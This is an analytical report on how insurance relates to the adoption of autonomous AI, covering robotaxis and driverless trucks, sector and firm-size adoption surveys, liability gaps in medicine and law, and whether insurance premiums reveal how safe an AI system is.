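There is no well-documented case of a driverless service that was ready to start but couldn't because no insurer would cover it. Factors other than insurance explain the main launches and setbacks.

| Case | Insurance | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis in Phoenix | A Munich Re affiliate backed passenger cover in 2017 | The public driverless service opened in 2020, after years of testing |
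| Cruise's taxis in San Francisco | No sign that a lack of cover stopped it | California suspended its permits in 2023, and General Motors stopped paying in 2024 |
| Aurora's trucks in Texas | Texas asked for no more than ordinary cover | Aurora took longer than planned to validate its system |
| Tesla's Cybercab for private buyers | Roamly announced cover five days after Tesla invited buyers | Tesla had to develop and build the car, and has faced a federal investigation |
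| Waymo's taxis in Munich | Allianz partnership in September 2026 | Waymo needs German approval and plans to launch at the end of 2027 |

Insurers had almost no data when they covered Waymo's passengers in Phoenix. In December 2017 Trov, an insurance start-up, agreed to cover them for lost belongings and medical costs, and a Munich Re affiliate took the risk despite the lack of claims (The Verge Today, 2017). Passenger cover is much cheaper to provide than liability cover, so the deal doesn't prove that insurers would have covered every risk. But it came almost three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

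Regulators can stop a driverless service by suspending its permits. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024 because of the time and money it would take to expand. When Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025, state law required a trained person behind the wheel.

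Driverless trucks went to the states that allowed them. Texas didn't require a special permit when Aurora started there, while California had long barred driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Aurora had delayed its launch from late 2024 to April 2025 to finish validating the system. A few weeks after the launch, it put a person back in the driver's seat, though not to drive, because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. The manufacturer used its influence to slow the deployment, as CSIS expects customers and lenders to do, but it was concerned about prototype parts rather than insurance.

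The supervised systems show the same order even more clearly. Tesla gave FSD to its first customers in 2020, and the company reports that it has since covered more than 15 billion miles. For most of that time, owners used it under ordinary motor policies that did not mention it, the same silent cover that many firms now have for AI agents. Lemonade's discount came more than five years after the first release.

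Waymo's European plans are the best evidence that insurance does not decide which sectors adopt autonomous AI first. Germany requires drivers to have insurance or another accepted guarantee. Waymo made its arrangement with Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, more than a year before its planned launch in Munich, while it was still waiting for approval from the authorities. Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance, called this sort of groundwork "just as critical as the technology." In *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (2026), Mario Herger, an author who campaigns for autonomous driving, says that the supposed problem of liability was solved long ago. That is too strong for the United States, where Tesla and its customers still don't know how a court would divide the blame.

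Companies announce partnerships with insurers but seldom announce that an insurer turned them down, so small developers may have abandoned projects for lack of cover without the public knowing. Most of the companies that did launch were backed by some of the richest firms in the world, so their experience would understate how much insurance matters to an ordinary business.

Driverless vehicles are also an unusually easy case because insurers already had extensive data on crashes. Insurers have nothing like Swiss Re's 200 billion miles of driving data to compare with an AI agent that gives legal advice or manages a company's payments. The vehicle evidence counts against the claim that physical work must wait for insurance, but it is weaker evidence that insurance won't delay agents where insurers have less experience.

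### Why fleets came before private owners

Robotaxi fleets have been running without drivers for six years, while private buyers are only now being offered a car that needs no supervision. This order is consistent with insurance influencing adoption, since a fleet's owner can bear its own losses and most families can't, but it is also consistent with cost and technology mattering more.

An invented example shows how little the premium matters to a fleet. Suppose a taxi's driver costs $60,000 a year and its insurance costs $15,000. If removing the driver triples the premium to $45,000, the company still saves $30,000 before paying for sensors, software and remote staff. The premium would have to rise fivefold, to $75,000, to cancel the saving on wages. A fleet that insures itself also avoids most of the loading, which is the part of a premium above expected claims.

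A private owner has no driver's wage to save, so the premium matters more in the decision to buy. EMARKETER cites an average of $3,159 a year to insure an electric car in the United States. A Cybercab's subscription costs $3,588 a year, so the two together would come to about $6,750. If an insurer charged half the usual price, as Lemonade does for supervised miles, the owner would save about $1,580 a year. That could persuade some buyers, but it depends on an insurer having enough of Tesla's data to be convinced that the risk is lower.

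A private owner also can't go without insurance where the law requires it. A few states accept a bond or deposit instead, but a family that has just spent $30,000 on a car is unlikely to have the cash. If insurers left the market after a bad accident, Waymo could keep its taxis running in many states by proving that it could pay its own claims, but most Cybercab owners would have to stop using their cars.

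But technology and cost also explain much of the gap. A fleet operator can keep its cars in areas it has mapped, clean and inspect them every night, and spread the cost of expensive sensors over many fares a day, while a private buyer wants a car that can go anywhere. Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026) reports that the Cybercab will drive itself only where Tesla's robotaxis operate, so far a handful of cities in Texas and Florida. Few families would buy one as their only car on those terms, however cheap the insurance.

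Mercedes-Benz has already tried taking liability away from the driver. From 2023 it offered Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let drivers in California and Nevada look away from the road in slow highway traffic. Mercedes said it would take responsibility while the system was driving. Few customers wanted it, and in 2026 Mercedes left it out of the updated version of its flagship car. Drivers apparently didn't think a feature limited to traffic jams was worth the price.

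The Cybercab could soon provide a better test. If Tesla delivers cars in several states and insurers offer private owners reasonably priced cover in only some of them, comparing sales in otherwise similar states would show how much insurance matters to buyers who can't self-insure. Tesla could also spare buyers from having to find an insurer by including insurance in the subscription. It has sold car insurance since 2019, and it knows more than any outside insurer about how often cars running its software crash.

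## Whether the order in which sectors adopt AI matches what can be insured

If insurance decides which sectors adopt autonomous AI first, sectors with good cover should adopt it before sectors with poor cover, even where the systems work equally well in both. This is hard to check because most statistics count firms that use any AI, and few count firms that let it act alone.

### What the adoption figures count

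Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any part of their work. In the period ending May 3, 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, said they had. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% across all firms, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December, a quarter of American firms and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing used AI, Fortune reported from the Bureau's figures.

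Sectors in Europe adopt AI in much the same order. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries. In 2025, more than a fifth of firms in IT services, publishing and telecommunications used at least three kinds of AI, compared with 5% or fewer in construction and in hotels and restaurants.

These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. TechInformed reports from Federal Reserve tables that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56.2% of workers. Only about one in ten of the businesses the Census Bureau approached replied, and firms interested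 in AI may have been more likely to reply.

The adoption figures also include a shopkeeper who asks ChatGPT to polish an advertisement. The closest official measure of autonomous use is whether AI has taken over a task from an employee. Of the American firms that used AI, 10.1% said this had happened in the previous six months, or about 1.8% of all firms, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Even this measure overstates autonomy, since an employee may still approve what the AI produces.

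Surveys also suggest that firms closely restrict what AI agents can do. A survey by the software company Workato and Harvard Business Review found that agents were not in charge of core business functions in late 2025 (Kulp 2025, *Business leaders still don’t trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows*). In a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

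Anthropic reported in February 2026 that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface, far more than any other field. Anthropic is especially popular with programmers, so its figures probably exaggerate software's lead. It also reported that a person seemed to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses ChatGPT records from established firms in many industries to compare job functions and levels of seniority. Such records show who uses AI inside a firm but not, by themselves, whether anyone checked the result.

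Offices lead in the use of AI, but physical industries already have some of the most autonomous systems, so a sector's rank can depend heavily on the measure. Transportation lags in the Census survey, along with construction and agriculture, yet robotaxis are the clearest example of AI working unsupervised. Autonomous robots are the least common AI technology in the European data, and their users are mainly oil refiners and makers of cars and other transport equipment.

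### Seven kinds of work

No survey asks the same question about autonomous AI in every field, so the entries for current use below are rough.

| Work | Evidence of capability | Current autonomous use | Who is liable, and under which policy | Legal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Strong, and automatic tests catch many mistakes | More than in any other office work | The firm bears damage to its own code; a software seller's E&O policy covers customers' losses | Few |
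| Customer service | Strong on routine questions, weaker on unusual ones | Common for simple requests | The firm that runs the agent, under professional, cyber or new AI policies | Few beyond consumer and privacy law |
| Marketing | Strong at producing text and images | Drafting is widespread, but a person usually approves publication | The advertiser or its agency, under the advertising part of general liability, which insurers can now exclude | Copyright and advertising law |
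| Legal work | Strong at research and drafting, with some invented citations | Little without a lawyer's review | The law firm, under professional liability | In most places only licensed lawyers can advise clients |
| Finance | Strong at spotting fraud, less certain for advice | Common in fraud checks and trading, limited in advice | The bank or adviser, under professional or crime policies or from its own funds | Rules on advice, and on explaining why a lender refused credit |
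| Medical diagnosis | Strong on some scans, patchier elsewhere | A few approved tests | The clinician or hospital, under malpractice cover, or the maker of the test | Device approval and medical licensing |
| Driverless transport | Strong in mapped cities, less proven for trucks | Robotaxis in a number of cities, few trucks | The fleet operator, under motor cover or from its own funds | Permits, and bans in some places |

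### When no doctor or lawyer checks the AI

AI is useful in medicine and law, but both carry heavy liability, so the wording of their insurance matters more than in most fields. Malpractice insurance normally still applies when a doctor uses AI as a tool. Insurance Business reports that researchers who read 559 US federal court opinions involving AI found that the courts had mostly applied existing legal rules.

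Malpractice policies typically cover professional services provided by the practice and the people they name, and this wording fits less well when no clinician is involved. Suppose a clinic's agent renews a prescription overnight, nobody reviews it and the patient is harmed. The patient would probably claim that the clinic was careless to trust the agent, and the policy may well cover that claim. But the insurer could argue that a renewal that no licensed person made is not a professional service. The clinic would have to ask its insurer whether it is covered.

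Lawyers' policies have a similar gap. They normally cover mistakes in the legal services a firm gives its clients, whatever tools the lawyers used, so a partner who signs a brief containing invented cases has made a familiar kind of mistake. The policies usually don't cover fines that a judge imposes on the lawyers. Even the best firms make such mistakes, and Trout and colleagues cite the admission by the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell that AI had put errors into a court filing. If an agent advised clients with no lawyer involved, the insurer might argue that nobody had provided legal services, and the firm might also be practicing law without a license.

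Licensing rules limit unsupervised AI in both professions whatever insurers do, so the effect of insurance is easiest to see where a state has relaxed those rules. In January 2026 Utah let a start-up called Doctronic use AI to renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors checking only the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic said it had already found a malpractice policy that covered the AI. The state's permission seems to have been harder to get than the insurance, though one company renewing familiar drugs is weak evidence about riskier work.

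A test for diabetic eye disease provides better evidence because it has been on sale for longer. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without an eye doctor. Its maker accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for such tests by mid-2023 in a large database of American health insurance claims, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes and most need regular eye checks.

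The test was legal, it worked and its maker was insured, yet few clinics used it. A clinic had to buy a special camera, fit the test into its appointments and earn enough from it to justify the effort. These are the ordinary obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. The example shows that good insurance isn't enough for rapid adoption, but clinics might still have refused to use the test without it.

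### Where the two views predict different things

Software development can't settle much, because it would adopt autonomous AI first under either view. But it counts slightly against the insurance view, because software companies went ahead even though liability policies don't cover the most likely accident, damage to the firm's own code or data. They presumably did so because backups kept the losses small.

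Finance is also a poor test, because banks have reasons to adopt AI early that don't depend on insurance. They have plenty of data, many repetitive tasks, and the money to build systems and bear their own losses. Trout and colleagues say that demand for AI cover is concentrated among technology suppliers, firms backed by private investors, and finance, law and medicine. Those are mostly the sectors that already use AI heavily, so cover and adoption could match even if insurance had no influence on adoption.

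Customer service has both good AI and a growing choice of policies, so either could explain why it adopted AI early. But firms started using chatbots for customer service when their insurance policies didn't mention them. Air Canada's chatbot made its mistake in 2022, years before anyone could buy a policy written for an AI agent.

Marketing could become a test, because the AI is capable and insurers can now exclude advertising claims that involve it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 52% of firms that use AI report using it for sales and marketing, the most common use. If agencies whose policies contain the exclusion keep using AI as before, the view that insurance decides adoption will look weaker. It is too soon to tell, and the risk is smaller while a person still approves each advertisement.

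At first sight, law and medicine fit the insurance view best. AI is good at much of the work, liability is heavy, insurance policy wording is uncertain and unsupervised use is rare. But licensing rules and the cost of checking AI's work would also lead us to expect little unsupervised use. The evidence for the insurance view would be stronger if firms held back even in states that had relaxed their licensing rules, and cited a lack of insurance as the reason.

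As the vehicle evidence showed, insurers arranged cover for driverless taxis before the main launches, which counts against the idea that physical work must wait for insurance. The two sides agree more about weak systems than their arguments suggest. Trout and colleagues write in a footnote that agents incapable of a job "simply aren't deployed," which is why insurers have little interest in them. Insurance can therefore affect adoption only in work that AI already does fairly well.

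### What insurance buyers say

Supporters of the insurance view cite the survey by Jia and colleagues more than any other. It found that more than 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. This is good evidence that many firms would like the cover, but it gives little reason to think they are delaying AI adoption until they can get it.

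The survey, conducted in February 2025, included only firms that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so it left out any firm that had given up on AI because it couldn't get cover. It also doesn't show that the respondents were willing to use AI without cover, because more than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI. Many of them may have been right at the time.

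The answers about price also need caution, and Jia and colleagues call them surprisingly high. A 10% increase for a firm that spends $50,000 a year on insurance would be $5,000, less than half of the $11,111 premium in the earlier example of a retailer's customer-service agent. Over 70% of medium-sized and large firms said they would pay at least 10% more, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms did, although they are the least able to absorb a loss. The researchers suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and think they have less at risk. Shavell's point about firms with few assets may also apply.

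### What managers say is holding them back

The earlier finding that 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors comes from a Boston Consulting Group survey of chief executives, reported by the World Economic Forum (2026). Nearly all the chief executives surveyed expected AI agents to produce measurable returns in 2026.

Trout and colleagues put this figure next to the 90% who want cover and write that the two are "no coincidence." But different people answered the two surveys, and the chief executives cited fear of errors rather than a lack of insurance. An airline worried about its AI booking agent might fear losing customers, having staff repair the mistakes, or facing an expensive lawsuit, and insurance helps mainly with the lawsuit.

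Surveys that ask firms to choose from a list of obstacles would be more useful if any of the lists mentioned insurance. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, offers eight reasons for not using AI:

- high cost
- lack of expertise
- poor data
- incompatible equipment or software
- unclear legal consequences
- privacy concerns
- ethical concerns
- AI not being useful to the business

The survey by Jia and colleagues also leaves insurance off its list of challenges, even though the Geneva Association represents insurers. Its respondents most often named a shortage of skilled people (36.5%) and poor data (34.2%). Neither survey therefore ranks lack of cover, which could be a minor problem that nobody thought worth listing or a real one that nobody asked about.

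In other surveys, firms explain their limited use of AI by a lack of skills or relevance. The main reason American firms give for not planning to use AI is that it doesn't apply to their business, and the second is that they don't know enough about what it can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce. In a survey of more than 1,200 businesses by the insurance broker Gallagher (2026), 63% used AI in at least part of their operations, up from 45% a year earlier. More than half named skills shortages as the main barrier to expanding it, the law firm CMS (2026) reports. This is notable because a broker has good reason to look for worries about insurance.

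Eurostat's question about legal consequences comes closest to measuring how much liability deters firms from using AI. Among EU firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 53.61% gave unclear legal consequences as a reason in 2025, behind lack of expertise at 70.31%. These figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

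Only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI and not adopted it, so those worried about legal consequences were about 6% of all firms. About 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it. A lack of insurance can hardly have stopped those firms. Eurostat leaves out financial companies and firms with fewer than ten people, so the 6% could be too low for the economy as a whole. It also covers all kinds of AI, and legal worries probably matter more to firms considering agents that act alone.

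Cette and colleagues found that industries in which more firms reported an obstacle to using AI also used less of it. This link was clearest for practical obstacles, such as missing expertise and unsuitable data, and for those it grew stronger over time. The link with legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened, although more firms were reporting them. If fear of liability were becoming the main obstacle, one would expect that link to strengthen. But firms often discover obstacles only after they start using AI, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect, and the data end before the American exclusions took effect.

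### Adoption by firm size

Small firms can't bear large losses, so a lack of insurance should deter them from using AI more than it deters large firms. Small firms do use AI less. In the EU, 17% of firms with 10 to 49 people used it in 2025, compared with 30% of firms with 50 to 249 and 55% of larger firms. *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, from Germany's statistics office, Destatis, gives 33%, 49% and 73% for German firms in 2026.

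In the EU, medium-sized firms are about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as small ones, and large firms are about 1.8 times as likely as medium-sized ones. In Germany both ratios are about 1.5. If the ability to self-insure explained this pattern, the gap between small and medium-sized firms should be the larger one. In the earlier calculation, a firm with $10 million in reserves had little reason to insure against a $1 million loss, and many firms with 200 employees already have reserves that large. Adoption instead rises by about the same ratio from medium-sized to large firms, which suggests that specialist staff, data and the number of tasks to automate matter more. But large firms may also use AI for bigger jobs, where the losses would be bigger too.

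AI use among the smallest American firms is also hard to explain if insurance decides who adopts first. Bonney and colleagues describe a J-shaped pattern: the very smallest firms use AI a little more than those just above them, and use then rises with size. Almost one in five of the smallest firms use AI, although they are the least able to pay for an accident. Many are probably consultants or designers working alone, for whom AI is useful and a large claim is unlikely. Others may have so little to lose that insurance doesn't interest them.

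A cleaner test would be to check whether the gap in AI adoption between medium-sized and large firms is wider in sectors where cover is poor. The Census Bureau publishes the adoption data this needs, by sector and firm size together, but nobody has a good measure of each sector's cover. Counting the policies on sale wouldn't provide one, because insurers launch policies where they expect customers.

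### Before and after the January 2026 exclusions

ISO's generative AI exclusions became available in January 2026. If they had surprised many firms into stopping, adoption that year should have fallen short of what firms had planned. No shortfall is visible in the national figures. In the winter of 2025–26, American firms expected about 22% of them to be using AI by the fall, and by December a quarter were. The Federal Reserve (2026) made a similar comparison for the first half of 2025, when adoption also kept pace with firms' plans.

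This comparison is weak for several reasons. The exclusions may not have reached many policies yet, and most business owners didn't know about them in June (Recamara, 2026, *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist*). CSIS says that today's policies generally cover AI, so strong adoption in 2026 doesn't refute its forecast of a slowdown. The Census figures would also miss a firm that kept using chatbots but canceled an autonomous agent.

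A longer "before" period would include a change in the survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about any business function, and the national rate jumped to 17.3%. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, found that the effect of the new wording differed greatly between industries. A sector's adoption could therefore seem to speed up or slow down around the time of the exclusions only because the question had changed. Only six weeks of comparable data come before January 2026.

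Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among U.S. firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones, the Census Bureau found. This looks like what the insurance view predicts. But ISO's forms don't apply in the EU, and the gap in AI use between large and small firms there grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World. The American gap probably has the same causes as the European one.

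No study has isolated the effect of insurance on AI adoption, but a method Cette and colleagues used to study employment rules could do it. They tested whether strict rules on hiring and firing slow the use of AI. Because countries with strict rules differ from others in many ways, they compared industries within countries. They multiplied each country's strictness by how often workers change jobs in each industry, since they expected the rules to matter most where turnover is high. Strict rules went with lower adoption in the high-turnover industries.

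An insurance version for American states would look like this:

adoption = state effect + industry effect + date effect + δ × (share of policies excluding AI × industry's reliance on those policies) + other factors

The state effect controls for differences between states in how inclined their firms are to adopt AI, and the industry and date effects do the same for industries and national trends. If insurance matters, δ should be negative, because adoption would slow most where exclusions are common and firms depend heavily on the policies that contain them. A researcher would want to run this regression on autonomous agents rather than on AI in general.

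Nobody seems to have published the share of policies that exclude AI, which makes it hard to test whether adoption follows insurance. A possible workaround is to compare builders' use of AI agents in Minnesota, the one state missing from the Trades Coverage count of filings, with their use in Wisconsin and Iowa. This would work only if Minnesota really has fewer exclusions and isn't missing from the count for some other reason. With only one state on one side and few builders using agents, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

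## Whether premiums can show how safe an AI system is

If insurance for AI agents became as common as car insurance, a hospital choosing between two agents could compare the cost of insuring each and treat the one that is cheaper to insure as safer. Supporters of AI insurance often hope for this, and also hope that premiums and policy conditions will make AI safer.

The claim that insurance prevents accidents and the claim that premiums reflect safety need separate evidence. An insurer might charge every customer the same price but refuse to cover any firm that lets an agent delete records without approval. That rule would probably prevent some accidents, but nobody could tell from the insurer's prices which firms were safest. Another insurer might set premiums that perfectly matched each agent's risk without changing how firms behave, because a $5,000 discount means little to a firm that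 saves $500,000 a year by leaving the agent unsupervised.

### What nuclear insurers got right

Insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a risk, and premiums are in dollars, so buyers with no technical knowledge can compare them.

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that premiums can be informative about risk, because insurers had to price reactor accidents before there had been many. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers had been closer.

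Some of that gap may have come from caution rather than foresight. An insurer that charges a lot because it is unsure of the risk will seem to have predicted an accident if one happens. But even if loading had made up three-quarters of the premium, the implied accident rate would have been more than 12 times the government's figure.

Nuclear premiums also distinguished between plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to outsiders, sends engineers to each site and adds a surcharge if they find problems. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. But it isn't clear how much the ratings added to what the regulator already knew.

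A premium can be useful even when the insurer has little data, because an insurer that wants to make a profit must expect to pay out less than it charges. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that covering an AI catastrophe would cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If a catastrophe would use up the whole limit, a 6% premium implies that the insurer thinks the chance of one is below 6% a year, but its estimate could be 5% or 0.05%. A low premium therefore gives more information than a high one, provided that the policy covers most of the possible harm.

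### How a policy limit can make the more dangerous system look safer

AI insurance policies often don't cover most of the possible harm. Suppose system A has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and system B has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 billion. The expected annual harm is $10,000 from A and $100,000 from B, or ten times as much. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so its expected payouts for the two systems may not differ in the same way.

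| Policy limit | Expected insured loss, system A | Expected insured loss, system B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $100 |
| $25 million | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| $50 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 million | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 billion | $10,000 | $100,000 |

With a $25 million limit, B should cost a quarter as much to insure as A before loading. B costs more to insure than A only when the limit exceeds $100 million, twice the highest published limit for AI cover. The loading may not correct the error, because B's accident is too rare to count in a 1-in-200-year capital test.

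Deductibles also hide small losses. A system that causes many of them, like the chatbot that made the same false promise to 1,000 customers, can cost its insurer nothing if each loss counts as a separate claim and falls below the deductible.

Trends in AI risk could make the problem with limits worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. But they think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If both trends continued, the premium for a policy with a fixed limit could fall while the expected harm rose.

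Cyber insurance has the same gap after nearly three decades. For insured businesses, it covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Harm that nobody sues over

A liability premium also leaves out harm for which victims can't win compensation in court. Suppose an agent that screens job applications wrongly rejects thousands of qualified older people. Few of them will learn why, and fewer will sue, so the agent could be cheap to insure.

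In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI objects to the idea that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Premiums also depend on liability law, so they can change when the law does, even if the AI system stays the same. In Tennessee, malpractice claims fell by about 40%, and *Data on Medical Malpractice Claims Against Anesthesiologists*, a post on the lawyer's blog Day on Torts, attributes part of the drop to new restrictions on lawsuits. If premiums fell after such restrictions, that would be weak evidence that doctors had become safer.

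Most firms' premiums currently contain no information about AI, because silent cover costs nothing extra. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income made a similar mistake with pandemics. They hadn't priced in long lockdowns, and many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Life insurers use models of epidemics to set their prices, and Trout thinks they coped fairly well with COVID-19. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing a risk they know they are covering, even a very uncertain one, but bad at pricing one they haven't thought of.

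### Why a premium can change when the risk hasn't

Insurers also have to set prices with little data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most early cyber insurance policies covered only data breaches, because state laws made companies report breaches but not most other attacks. Companies don't have to report most AI failures either, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved.

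When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, cyber insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Even a company that had just improved its security could have had its premium tripled, so a higher premium did not necessarily mean that the company had become less safe.

Competition can also push premiums too low, because insurers entering a new market may undercharge to win customers and to collect claims data before their rivals do. Lemonade's half-price rate for supervised self-driving might reflect lower risk, a wish to attract Tesla owners or both, and the price alone doesn't show which.

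Outsiders seldom see premiums, because businesses negotiate them in private and certificates of insurance normally leave them out. A customer might learn more from how much risk an insurer keeps instead of passing to reinsurers. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have been keeping more of their risk, which suggests growing confidence. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers.

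Insurers also often depend on the manufacturer for data. Swiss Re needed Waymo's mileage to study Waymo's robotaxis, and Lemonade needs Tesla's records. Trout and colleagues want the companies that supply AI models to give insurers similar data on their customers, including which tools an agent uses, how often the supplier's safety filters block requests and whether a person still approves important actions. Insurers would learn much more about these customers from such records than from a questionnaire. But the supplier would be a main source of information about faults in its own model, and a change in how it counted blocked requests could make the model seem safer to every insurer at once.

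### Discounts for safer anesthesia

The evidence that insurers can make their customers safer is stronger. Trout and colleagues' most striking example comes from medicine. Malpractice premiums for American anesthesiologists rose in the 1970s. In response, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors study insurers' confidential files on finished malpractice claims to find out what went wrong. The project used the results to promote better practices, and insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted them.

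Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

The order of events makes it hard to give the discounts much of the credit. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reported that many insurers had cut premiums because they were already paying out less on anesthesia claims. Some were only then agreeing to discounts for doctors who followed the society's 1986 monitoring standards.

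In July 1990 an Alabama insurer began giving a 20% discount to anesthesiologists who agreed to monitor and document the oxygen in patients' blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath. Colorado's insurer had published safety guidelines about four years earlier, but it didn't require doctors to follow them or offer a discount. Claims in Colorado still fell, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), and the insurer credited its guidelines. If it was right, insurers can reduce claims by spreading information, even without a financial reward.

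Insurers had tools besides discounts. APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* reports that a California insurer was writing the society's standards into its own policies. But doctors had their own reasons to improve, and better monitors became available in the same years. The foundation's president, Pierce, wrote in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that the causes of the improvement were "hotly debated". He gave much of the credit to standards and monitoring devices, and also listed better training, more qualified practitioners and better-organized departments.

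Anesthesia premiums did show that the specialty had become safer, but only after a delay. APSF's *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* describes how Harvard's malpractice program cut the price of covering anesthesiologists relative to other doctors for three years in a row, because claims had fallen. The delay matters little for a medical specialty that changes over decades, but an AI agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times before the first lawsuit ends.

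### Nuclear plants and cyber insurance

Nuclear power has a similar record of discounts and improving safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that covers only members of the institute. The institute's inspections now affect their premiums. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

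The discounts are probably too small to explain this. A site with one reactor pays $1.1 million a year for liability cover, so the largest difference, about 40%, is worth about $440,000. A large reactor sells several hundred million dollars of electricity a year, and an accident could destroy it. Trout thinks the institute relies mostly on peer pressure, backed by the threat of action by the regulator. It once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Three Mile Island plant already had liability insurance when its accident happened.

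Some cyber insurers monitor their customers' systems as well as giving discounts for good security. The evidence from cyber insurance comes from loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. Trout and colleagues report that the quarter of leading cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, more than 20 percentage points below the market. The gap between this group and the quarter with the highest loss ratios grew from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that careful insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

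There are other ways to get a low loss ratio:

- **Luck.** Trout and colleagues sort the insurers by their results, so there would be a gap every year even if the insurers were equally good. The data cover 20 insurance groups, so each quarter contains only five.
- **Higher prices.** If an insurer pays $45 million of claims on $100 million of premiums, its loss ratio is 45%. If it charged $140 million for the same policies, the ratio would be 32%.
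- **Choosing customers.** An insurer that turns away badly protected companies improves its own results, but criminals can still attack the companies it rejected.

Specialists such as Beazley, which sell security services along with insurance, also report low ratios. This is better evidence, though these insurers can choose their customers too. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but the insured firms may have been better run to begin with.

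A study of car insurance separates these explanations better. Some American drivers let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but drivers who did became about 30% safer once monitoring began, according to Trout. Insurance can therefore change behavior when the insurer measures it directly and the customer can control it. A firm that decides how much freedom to give its AI agent is in a similar position if the insurer can see the agent's logs.

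### What cyber insurers failed to do

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers did little to reduce cyber risk, and expect them to do no better with most AI. In their account, cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Because the insurers couldn't measure security well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Thorough checks would have helped, but brokers and customers disliked them, and an insurer that required them risked losing business to a rival with a shorter form.

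Companies therefore had little financial reason to improve their security. If a company paid $40,000 a year for its policy, even a 25% discount would save it $10,000, far less than the cost of a serious security program.

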